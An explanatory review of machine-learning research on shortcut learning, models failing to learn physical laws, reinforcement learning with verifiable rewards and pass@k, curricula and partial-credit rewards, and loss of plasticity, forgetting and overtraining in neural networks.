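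Classical theorems connect generalization to the simplicity of a family of rules. The newer explanations rely on the simplicity of the single rule that training selects, measured for example by the size of its weights. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue that no theorem connects this property to generalization. The claim that such rules will do well is then an assumption about the data. The compressibility of real datasets makes the assumption more plausible, but it does not guarantee that the rule that training selects is the right one for a given task.

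### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data and on similar test data but fails when conditions change. Suppose a network learns to detect pneumonia from equal numbers of X-rays from hospitals A and B, where 90% of the patients at A have pneumonia but only 10% of those at B do. Each hospital prints its own mark on its X-rays. A network that looks only at the mark will be right 90% of the time, both in training and on new X-rays from A and B. At a hospital that uses neither mark, it will have no basis for a prediction.

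More X-rays of the same kind would not correct this. A better remedy is to choose training images so that pneumonia is equally common in those from each hospital, because the mark then gives no information about the disease.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. They trained several kinds of network to predict the next move from the moves so far. The transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. A network can predict legal moves without tracking the whole board, because different boards can allow the same moves. When fine-tuned on new tasks, the networks were more likely to make the same prediction for two different boards if those boards allowed the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned one network to reconstruct the board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves.

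Learning to predict moves was still useful for other tasks. After this training, the transformer identified which player had more pieces on the board with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for a transformer trained on that task from scratch.

### Was the model too small, or its data too narrow?

The transformer might have learned Newton's law if it had been larger. Liu and colleagues examined part of this objection and found that the original model had only a rough map of space. An untrained transformer represents neighboring bins as no more related than distant ones, so it has to learn from the data which bins are close together. Even after the model had trained on 20 billion tokens, the best linear readout of position from its representations of the bins had an R² of only 0.86. Without accurate positions, a model can't calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

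They then varied the number of bins, the amount of data and how many numbers represented each bin. Using more than about eight numbers per bin helped little, and with 7,000 bins the improvement from more data slowed sharply. Cutting the bins from 7,000 to 128 improved the map greatly. These experiments used points on a sine wave instead of orbits and did not vary the number of layers, so they leave open whether a much larger model would learn the law.

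The evidence from existing large models is mixed. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions in five solar systems and ten of the 450 force values for each, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the predictions for the remaining values were poor, although the models' training text included plenty of physics. *NewtPhys* (Cavada, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 models that process both images and text, including two leading commercial ones. They did reasonably well on commonsense questions about physical scenes but struggled with Newtonian quantities such as forces. The results for video models are more hopeful. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) reports that models trained only to predict video learn to reproduce physical laws to varying degrees.

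In the original simulations, the star was far heavier than its planets, and the planets did not affect one another. To test whether these data were too narrow, Vafa and colleagues trained another transformer on 10 million pairs of bodies with more similar masses, so that both masses affected the motion. The results were nearly the same, and the formula that best fit the new model's force predictions was F ∝ m₁/exp(r).

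But these pairs still moved in ellipses. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu suggests training on more varied systems, including chaotic ones, where Newton's laws still apply but a model can't predict the motion by continuing an ellipse. Neither group trained a model on such data, so narrow training data remain a plausible explanation.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, which is that the fine-tuning may have erased what the model had learned. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size, but left its weights unchanged and trained only a linear readout of its activations to predict the force. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the readout's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After they fine-tuned the whole network, the correlation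 was 0.05. Fine-tuning had weakened the network's information about speed and distance, but not about mass.

Internò and colleagues blame the failure on fine-tuning data in which every star had the same mass. That was true of the test on our own solar system, which has only one star, but star masses varied in the larger test that produced the five formulas.

Being able to read the force from a model doesn't show that the model uses forces to predict orbits, since the force could be read even more accurately from the ellipse-fitting model that Liu and colleagues trained. The objection does show that poor results after fine-tuning don't prove the information was never there, only that this kind of further training failed to make use of it.

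## Language models that cannot learn from rewards they never receive

The multiplication and orbit models had a correct answer to learn from in every training example. In reinforcement learning, a system produces its own answers and learns only from the rewards they receive. If a language model never produces a correct answer to a hard problem, it gets no reward for that problem, even if the same network could solve it with different weights.

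Developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to improve language models at mathematics, programming and other tasks where an automatic procedure, called a verifier, can check whether an answer is correct. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, choosing its words partly at random so that the answers differ. The verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

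A widely used version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), calculates an advantage for each answer:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, r̄ is the average reward in the group, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. To update the weights, GRPO multiplies each answer's advantage by the gradient of the log of that answer's probability, then adds up the results.

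If one answer in a group of 16 is right, the average reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24. The right answer gets an advantage of about 3.9 and each wrong answer gets about −0.26, so a rare success has a large effect. But if all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the average of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that such groups tend to come from problems the model cannot yet solve, which are the ones it would have to learn from to improve further.

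### How often a group contains a success

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, a group of G answers contains at least one success with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴳ

| How often the model solves the problem | Groups of 16 with a success | Groups of 512 with a success |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 tries | 81% | Nearly 100% |
| Once in 100 tries | 15% | 99% |
| Once in 1,000 tries | 1.6% | 40% |
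| Once in 1,000,000 tries | 0.0016% | 0.05% |

A model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries needs, on average, about 63 groups of 16 tries to get one it can learn from, while a model that succeeds once in a million tries needs about 62,500. Once learning starts, each success makes the next more likely, so progress can speed up suddenly after a long wait.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a model with 14 billion weights on real software bugs from the SWE-bench benchmark. After 146 steps, only about 5% of its attempts passed any test. The training run was stable, but the model's average reward had not risen and it had gained no new ability to fix bugs. The lack of successes was one problem. Two others were the small number of tasks, about 280, and the single reward at the end, which could not show which of about ten commands had mattered.

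### One attempt or many

A model that scores higher after training may have learned to solve new problems, or it may have become more reliable on problems that it already solved occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish these using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. For one problem, the expected value is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the same formula as for a training group. In practice, researchers collect n attempts, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and calculate

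pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n include a correct one, and the researchers average it over all problems.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion on six mathematics benchmarks, and also tested models on programming and on problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models (the models before this training) caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts per problem on the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model scored about 9 percentage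 points higher than its trained counterpart.

The researchers also ran their own training on the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, using 2,000 mathematics problems and keeping 821 others for testing.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
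| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain on new problems came in the first 150 steps, while most of the loss with 256 attempts came later.

A model's average score can rise while it loses the ability to solve some problems. Suppose a base model solves problem A on 30% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After training, it solves A on 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average score with one attempt per problem has risen from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only A. Similarly, on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, a base model with 7 billion weights solved 23 problems at least once. A trained version solved only 19, all of which were among those 23.

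Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms and found little difference between them. On new problems, each trained model scored more than 40 points lower with one attempt than the base model did with 256 attempts.

The size of the network did not limit these models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a 7-billion-weight Qwen model that learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. Yue and colleagues found that it solved more problems than its base model however many attempts they allowed. A network of this size can therefore have abilities that the usual reinforcement learning did not give it, although here they came from the stronger model.

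### What pass@k can and cannot show

A high pass@256 may be of little practical use, because someone still has to pick out the right answer. A model whose accuracy on new problems rises from 10% to 28% has learned something valuable, even if it could already solve those problems occasionally. The dispute is over whether this kind of training can also teach a model to solve problems it otherwise never would.

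A model can reach a correct answer by luck. Answers in AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind rare successes. They found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest problems that the base model solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On AIME 2024, they found one for five out of six problems, leaving out an ambiguous case. The results followed the same pattern in programming, where guessing is much less likely to work because an answer must pass every test.

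The word "never" is also hard to make precise. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to every possible text, including every correct solution, so researchers can show only that it failed in a certain number of attempts. Even 128 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of about 2%. Whether an ability counts as new can therefore depend on how many attempts researchers allow.

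### Does longer training help?

One objection to the results of Yue and colleagues is that they did not train their models for long enough. ProRL, a 2025 project, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for thousands of steps, using several methods to keep its answers varied. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can solve, particularly on puzzles where the starting model did badly.

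*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), co-written by several of ProRL's developers, tested the ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per question and counted the questions that each model solved at least once. Out of 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that the starting model did not, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Some of these differences are luck, since a very rare success may turn up in one model's attempts and not in the other's, but luck alone should produce about as many gains as losses.

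On a hard graph-coloring task, ProRL answered 96% of questions correctly with one attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model. With 2,048 attempts, both reached 100%. On a leg-counting task, ProRL led 28% to 4% with one attempt, but the starting model led 40% to 30% with 1,024. On three puzzle tasks, ProRL stayed ahead even at the largest number of attempts shown.

Wu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-weight model in two ways on the same collection of problems. Supervised training on written solutions kept or increased the number of questions solved with 256 attempts on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced that number on four. On Minerva, the model scored 41% with one attempt after reinforcement learning and 36% after supervised training. With 256 attempts, it scored 55% after reinforcement learning and 67% after supervised training.

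### Can reliable steps add up to a new ability?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that making existing skills more reliable can itself create new abilities. Suppose a problem takes five independent steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time. Its chance of solving the whole problem is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 70%, that chance becomes 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The chance of at least one correct solution in a group of 16 attempts then rises from about 4% to 95%, so the model can also start learning from the full problem.

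To test this, the researchers invented calculations in four algebraic systems that were probably new to the models. In one, each state has three letters, and combining two states means adding the letters' positions in the alphabet, counting from A = 0 and wrapping around after Z. For example, ACZ combined with BBC gives BDB. The models trained only on single calculations and were then tested on chains of two to five. Of the chains that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% were solved at least one time in eight after training, and the average success rate on these was about 60%.

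This is good evidence that training on parts of a problem can make the whole problem practical to solve, but weaker evidence that the base models could not solve the chains at all. A model with a true success rate of 0.24% would have about a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row, but a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts. The training also made the Llama and Gemma models noticeably worse at some single calculations that they had previously done well.

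*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives evidence for both sides. It examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterward. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. But when the researchers restarted training from an apparent plateau and continued for 2,000 steps, accuracy rose from 30% to 41%, which they describe as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning.

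Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a model with about 1 billion weights through 13 stages of training. On GSM8K, its accuracy with one attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share of problems it solved with 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They conclude that the model mostly already had the knowledge, which is plausible because the share solved with 256 attempts was high from the start. However, that share still rose slightly, whereas Yue and colleagues usually saw a decrease.

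Evidence from inside the models is less direct. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that weights change along nearly straight lines during training and takes this as a sign that training amplifies existing behavior. But steady improvement on each step of a long problem can produce a sharp improvement on the whole problem, as in the five-step example. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features related to reasoning that were absent early in training and present by the end. These features suggest that training built something new, but they do not establish that the model could solve problems it could not solve before.

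The usual recipe mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, but reinforcement learning in general is not limited to this. The clearest counterexamples come from experiments that changed the problems or the rewards. These experiments used fairly small open models, so they do not show how much new ability comes from the far larger training runs behind leading commercial models.

### Easier problems first

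Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave a language model with 1.5 billion weights a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model had to give the path from the center to a particular endpoint. Before reinforcement learning, it never succeeded, although choosing a branch at random and following it without error would be right one time in ten.

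Ordinary reinforcement learning left the model's success rate at zero, as did three methods meant to provide better feedback or more varied answers. Two of these methods judge a step in an answer by completing the answer several times from before and after that step, then comparing the success rates. If every completion fails, both rates are zero, so every step scores zero. When Prakash and Buvanesh used a more capable model for the completions, many steps received nonzero scores, but the model in training still failed and often just repeated characters.

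Mixing in an equal number of graphs with five branches of five nodes solved the problem without any change to the algorithm. The model therefore had the capacity to learn, but it needed problems on which it could earn its first rewards. Another copy, trained only on these smaller graphs, got about 65% of the large ones right.

The easier problems helped only if they required the right skills. Graphs with two branches of five nodes taught the model to try two branches and then stop. With five branches of two nodes, it could find the answer by looking up a single connection, so it never learned to go back and try another branch. Neither mixture helped with the large graphs. But a mixture of all four kinds of graph worked, which is useful because developers often cannot tell in advance which easier problems will help.

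### Partial credit

Sun and colleagues tested a different remedy on programming puzzles based on the game Manufactoria, in which players build machines that sort robots by the colored patterns they carry. They wrote new puzzles in an invented programming language, so a model could not have memorized the solutions. A model with 4 billion weights solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Training that rewarded only programs that passed every test did not improve the model.

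The researchers then rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed, so failed programs could receive different scores. With this reward alone, progress leveled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. But when they used partial credit as a warm-up and then switched to the strict reward, the model's success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly and reached 100% on the test puzzles.

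The long wait makes sense given the number of attempts per step. With 768 attempts, a success rate of 0.5% would produce about four correct programs, enough for the strict reward to begin working. The result is the strongest evidence here that reinforcement learning can teach a model to do something it practically could not do before, since no teacher supplied solutions. But the training relied on tests that could distinguish a nearly correct program from a hopeless one. The intermediate answers that made parity and multiplication learnable played a similar role in supervised training.

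The new skills did not transfer to every kind of problem. In separate experiments with programs that simulate bouncing balls, trained models did fairly well on harder versions and on combinations of familiar features, but poorly on cases that needed a different approach, such as starting conditions that make a ball repeat the same path forever.

### Hints and worked solutions

Hints that supply part of the answer can help a model solve a problem it otherwise couldn't. Cai and colleagues mention one method that starts a model near the end of a worked solution, so it only has to find the last steps, and then moves the starting point back. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) lists other options for groups of attempts that all fail, such as revising a failed attempt with a known answer or getting suggestions from outside the model.

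Cai and colleagues gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find the limit of its abilities. They chose ten problems that the model rarely solved and ten that it narrowly failed to solve, and trained it on a stronger model's solutions to these 20. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, and ran the whole cycle three times.

Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, training with a teacher's solutions raised the average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, the base models had left 538 test problems unsolved. After training with the teacher's solutions, the models could solve 226 of these but could no longer solve 38 others that they had solved before. Because the models had outside help, the gain does not show what they could have discovered by themselves.

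Ordinary reinforcement learning changes what models can solve only slightly on average, but the effect varies widely with the model and the problems. One Qwen model's pass@256 rose from 12% to 37% on AIME 2025, while a Llama model's fell from 74% to 55% on another benchmark.

### Searching more widely

The simplest way to explore more is to sample more answers per problem. *BroRL* (2025) started from a model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps of ProRL training. Further training with 16 answers per problem left its average mathematics score at about 62%, while training with 512 led to further improvement. Yue and colleagues found that sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 slightly improved results when the model had many attempts at each problem, although the base model still did better.

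Sampling larger groups of answers takes more compute and does not make each answer more likely to succeed. On average, one group of 512 contains as many successes as 32 groups of 16. If the model's success rate is one in a million, there will almost always be no successes either way.

Deliberate exploration changes what a system tries. The classic example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must climb ladders and avoid a skull to reach a key before scoring any points. DeepMind's DQN, which learned to play many Atari games well, scored zero on it in 2015. Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019, kept a record of the places it had reached, returned to one of them, and explored from there. It made progress before earning any reward and eventually averaged more than 43,000 points.

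Go-Explore could return to the exact places it had visited because the game's software could restore a saved position. A language model can also resume an unfinished solution from any point, but it is much harder to tell which ones are worth returning to. Yue and colleagues add that there are vastly more possible texts than possible moves in a game, and that most departures from what a model already tends to write are nonsense. Pretraining lets a model find its first correct answers, but it also keeps the search close to the kinds of answers the model already gives.

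## Networks that lose the ability to learn as training continues

A network that learns well at first can later become worse at learning, even if every example comes with a correct answer. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated it in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* by training image networks on thousands of tasks in a row.

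Each task was to tell apart two kinds of object, such as cats and houses, in ImageNet photographs. ImageNet's 1,000 categories give about half a million possible pairs. For each pair, the network went through 1,200 training images 250 times, and the researchers then tested it on 200 new ones. The network kept its weights for the next task, except those in the output layer, which the researchers reset. The tasks did not become harder over time, so a fall in accuracy would mean the network was learning less from each one.

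The networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, their accuracy had fallen at every learning rate shown, to near or below that of a linear network, which has no hidden layers. The linear network could not lose plasticity because its only layer was the one the researchers reset. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reported a fall from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th.

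The network had the same number of weights throughout, so the set of functions it could represent did not change. New random weights would have restored its original ability to learn. In a second experiment, an 18-layer network learned to recognize five categories of image, then ten, and so on up to 100, while continuing to train on the old categories. At first it did better than an identical network trained from scratch, with new random weights, on the same categories. After 40 categories it began to do worse, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.

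To fix this, the researchers developed continual backpropagation, which adds one operation to ordinary training. It keeps a running score for each unit, based on the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. From time to time, it gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the reset barely disturbs what the network already does. It then exempts the new unit from replacement for a while, because a unit with no outgoing weights would otherwise score lowest again. In a layer of 512 units, the method replaced about one unit every 200 updates. It eliminated the loss of plasticity in the 100-category experiment and outperformed the other methods on the ImageNet pairs.

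Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent needs a random component to keep learning, though their results are less clear-cut. A penalty on large weights, which involves no randomness, kept the network improving over at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks. On another test, which scrambled the pixels of handwritten digits differently for each task, the penalty reduced the loss of plasticity but did not prevent it.

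### What changes inside the network

Units can stop responding during training. A unit of the most common type outputs zero whenever its total weighted input is negative. If its inputs always lie between 0 and 1 and training pushes all its weights below zero, its output and the slope of the loss with respect to its weights are zero for every example. Gradient descent then cannot change the weights, and the unit is called dead. On the scrambled digits, up to 25% of units were dead after 800 tasks. With Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, the figure reached about 60%.

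Weights also tend to grow. Many networks contain normalization layers, which rescale signals so that multiplying certain weights by a constant leaves the output unchanged. *SingularClip* (2026) describes how growth in those weights slows learning. Doubling them halves their gradient, so plain gradient descent takes a step half as large. Since the weights are also twice as large, their relative change is a quarter of what it was.

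A network's internal features can become less diverse as well. Dohare and colleagues measured this with the effective rank of a layer:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

Here pₖ is the share of the layer's activity along the k-th of its independent directions (formally, the k-th singular value divided by the sum of all singular values). Four equally active directions give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% of the activity and three others have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2. Most units then duplicate one another, which leaves the network little to build on when it learns the next task.

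These changes accompany the loss of plasticity but do not fully explain it. Dropout, a method that randomly switches off units during training, made the loss of plasticity worse in the digit experiment without much affecting any of the three measures. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) reviews several studies in which these measures were inconsistent or misleading. In *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026), effective rank correctly ordered the training methods on the ImageNet tasks, while the size of the weights depended mainly on the type of network. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) notes that combinations of remedies tend to work best, which suggests that the loss of plasticity has several causes.

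Preventing the decline does not guarantee good learning either. *NeuMoSync* (2026) reports that continual backpropagation and a similar method kept performance from falling on tasks with random labels, but the networks learned little from each task.

In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) attribute much of the problem to abrupt switches between tasks. When they made the switches gradual, for example by slowly raising the share of training examples from the new task, networks lost much less plasticity on their four benchmarks. They argue that a sudden switch can leave the weights in a poor local minimum of the new task's loss function, whereas gradient descent can follow a minimum that moves a little at a time.

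However, abrupt switches can't be the only cause. Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk on a floor with constant friction. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. The floor never changed, but the robot's behavior did, which changed the data it learned from.

### Do language models lose plasticity?

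The best direct test, *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026), used natural text in nine languages. The researchers trained transformers with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then Chinese, and so on through eight languages, and then repeated the cycle with fresh text. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded the copy.

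Training on other languages initially helped the larger models learn Vietnamese, but every model eventually began to learn it more slowly. The smallest declined after the first cycle, while a model with 83 million weights declined only after the seventh. The researchers fitted a formula for the number of 5-billion-token blocks, T, before the decline begins in a model with P weights:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269

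Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by about 77%. The formula predicts that the decline would begin after 1.8 trillion tokens in a model with a billion weights and after about 9 trillion in one with 7 billion. Both models are far larger than any tested. The effect was also small enough that differences between the languages often obscured it.

Three of the smaller models lost plasticity even when all eight languages were mixed, so ordinary pretraining may cause it too. Dead units, growing weights and changes in the attention heads appeared in some models, but none consistently tracked the decline.

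Loss of plasticity in one stage of training can also limit what a model learns in the next. Developers commonly fine-tune a language model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning. *When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) compares a 4-billion-weight model after 2 and 32 passes through such solutions. The two versions scored 15.2% and 15.8% on a mathematics benchmark, but the 32-pass version gained less from reinforcement learning. It had become so confident that its answers varied little, which left reinforcement learning with fewer alternatives to compare. Averaging its weights with those of the original model and resetting the units most responsible for the overconfidence restored the gains.

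The two versions had nearly equal scores before reinforcement learning, so the benchmark did not predict the difference. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) notes more generally that an evaluation measures a model's answers at one moment, but further training may change two equally good models by very different amounts.

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in how developers choose pretraining settings. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. For a billion-weight model trained on 140 tokens per weight, the usual setting of 0.1 gave the best predictions after pretraining, but 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. Models with up to 4 billion weights also benefited from more weight decay than usual.

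Other experiments found little loss of the ability to learn. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) fine-tuned a model with half a billion weights on three tasks in a row, and the later tasks became only slightly harder to learn. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-weight robot-control model kept learning new tasks through reinforcement learning with little forgetting. Training changed only about 100 million added weights, and the success or failure of each attempt provided very little information to learn from.

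Short task sequences like these may end before any loss of plasticity appears, since Dohare and colleagues found that a few tasks may cause none. But *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) found that continued reinforcement learning made a language model worse at learning later tasks, and that storing some of the learned information as text avoided this. Language models can therefore lose plasticity, but there is no evidence yet that the largest ones lose enough to matter in normal use.

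### Forgetting is a different failure

Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs with 95% accuracy and is then trained to tell cars from trucks. If it reaches 95% on vehicles but falls to 60% when retested on animals, it has suffered catastrophic forgetting. If it still gets 95% on animals but reaches only 80% on vehicles, where a newly initialized network would reach 95%, it has lost plasticity.

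A common way to prevent forgetting is to penalize changes to the old weights, but this can also hold back new learning. Take a single weight w whose best value is 1 for the old task and 3 for the new one, and let the loss during the new training be

(w − 3)² + λ(w − 1)²

The first term is the error on the new task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training then settles at w = (3 + λ)/(1 + λ).

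| Penalty λ | Final weight | Error on old task | Error on new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

Researchers call this the stability–plasticity dilemma. A large network is less constrained than a single weight because it may have settings that do well on both tasks. But if those settings are far from the old weights, the penalty still makes them harder to reach. Replay, which mixes old examples into the new training, lets the weights move as long as the old answers stay right. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that replay significantly reduced forgetting in language models.

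Resetting units or shrinking weights can help a network regain lost plasticity, but may also erase something useful it has learned. Continual backpropagation therefore resets only the least-used units.

### When more pretraining makes a model worse

Longer pretraining can make a language model better before fine-tuning but worse afterward. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) call this catastrophic overtraining in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion weights, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions. They tuned the learning rate separately for each version and averaged the results over three runs.

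Before fine-tuning, the model always improved with more pretraining. After fine-tuning, however, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a benchmark of science questions. Overall, it performed about as well as a version pretrained on only 1.5 trillion. A 7-billion-weight model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens showed no such decline, but developers often use more tokens than that. Llama 3 8B, for example, was trained on 15 trillion.

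To find out why this happens, Springer and colleagues added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of much smaller models. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions. Early in pretraining, the model improves faster than it becomes fragile, so more training still helps. Later, the added fragility outweighs the improvement. Smaller fine-tuning steps limit the damage but may be too small for the model to learn the new task well.

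Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace the fragility to the way developers lower the learning rate during pretraining. They measured how much a model's predictions changed when they slightly disturbed its weights. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-weight model, this sensitivity stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose sharply when the rate fell. Forgetting after fine-tuning rose at the same time.

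This evidence is correlational, and the learning rate is probably not the whole explanation. In Springer and colleagues' small-scale experiments, every model finished pretraining with a learning rate of zero, yet those trained on more tokens were more fragile. Longer runs also take more steps at low learning rates, so it is hard to separate the effect of training length from that of the low learning rate.

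Researchers also disagree about whether overtraining is a loss of plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues treat it as one, while Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained models as more plastic because they readily learn new features and forget old ones. The damage to general abilities fits Rofin and colleagues' view, but the weaker instruction-following that Springer and colleagues found fits the view that plasticity is lost. Rofin and colleagues did not test how well their models followed new instructions.

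Several changes to training reduce the problem. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) recommends keeping the learning rate constant after its initial rise. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that overtraining did less harm if the model moved gradually from pretraining to fine-tuning, or if it continued to train on some pretraining text. Liu and Mou found something similar when tasks changed gradually.

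### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on three tasks for a 3-billion-weight language model and one for a robot-control model. They trained dozens of models with different settings so they could compare models that were equally good at the new task. The models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their old abilities.

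Their explanation is that a new task usually has many good solutions, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to what the model already does. They measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ π₀(y) ln(π₀(y) / π(y))

where π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after training. The sum covers all possible answers, and the researchers averaged it over inputs from the new task.

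One of the paper's experiments used a small network that had learned to recognize digits and items of clothing. Its new task was to look at a digit and name any even digit if it was even, or any odd digit if it was odd. Suppose the network originally gives an image of a 4 a probability of 60% for "4", 20% for "2" and 20% for "7". It can reach 98% accuracy by changing these to 73.5%, 24.5% and 2%, which gives a KL divergence from the original probabilities of about 0.30. If the training label for this image is always "2", the network might change them to 1%, 97% and 2%. Its accuracy is the same, but the KL divergence is about 2.60.

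Reinforcement learning tends to make the smaller change because it trains on answers the model already gives. For the same reason, it works poorly on problems the model never solves. In the digit experiment, the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much networks forgot about clothing. It accounted for 71% in the language models, so other factors also matter there.

Shenfeld and colleagues then worked out which correct labels would keep the KL divergence as small as possible. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the choice of answers matters more than the algorithm, although such labels are much harder to work out for a language model.

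*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but attributes this to how reinforcement learning treats models that start with several distinct kinds of answer. Rofin and colleagues found that models trained with smaller steps forgot less than models fine-tuned to the same training loss with larger steps.

### Retraining from scratch

Developers can avoid both forgetting and lost plasticity by training a new network from scratch on the old and new data together. Dohare and colleagues describe this as the most common way to add a large amount of new data. It works if the developers still have the old data, have enough computing time, and can finish before the new network is out of date.

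The computation needed for retraining rises quickly with the number of updates. If data arrive in 20 equal batches and the developers retrain on everything so far after each one, they process 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 batches, compared with 20 if they trained on each batch once. For a large language model, Dohare and colleagues put the cost of each retraining in the millions of dollars.

Going back to an earlier version of the same model takes less computation because it keeps most of the pretraining, but developers may have to try several versions to find one that still learns well.

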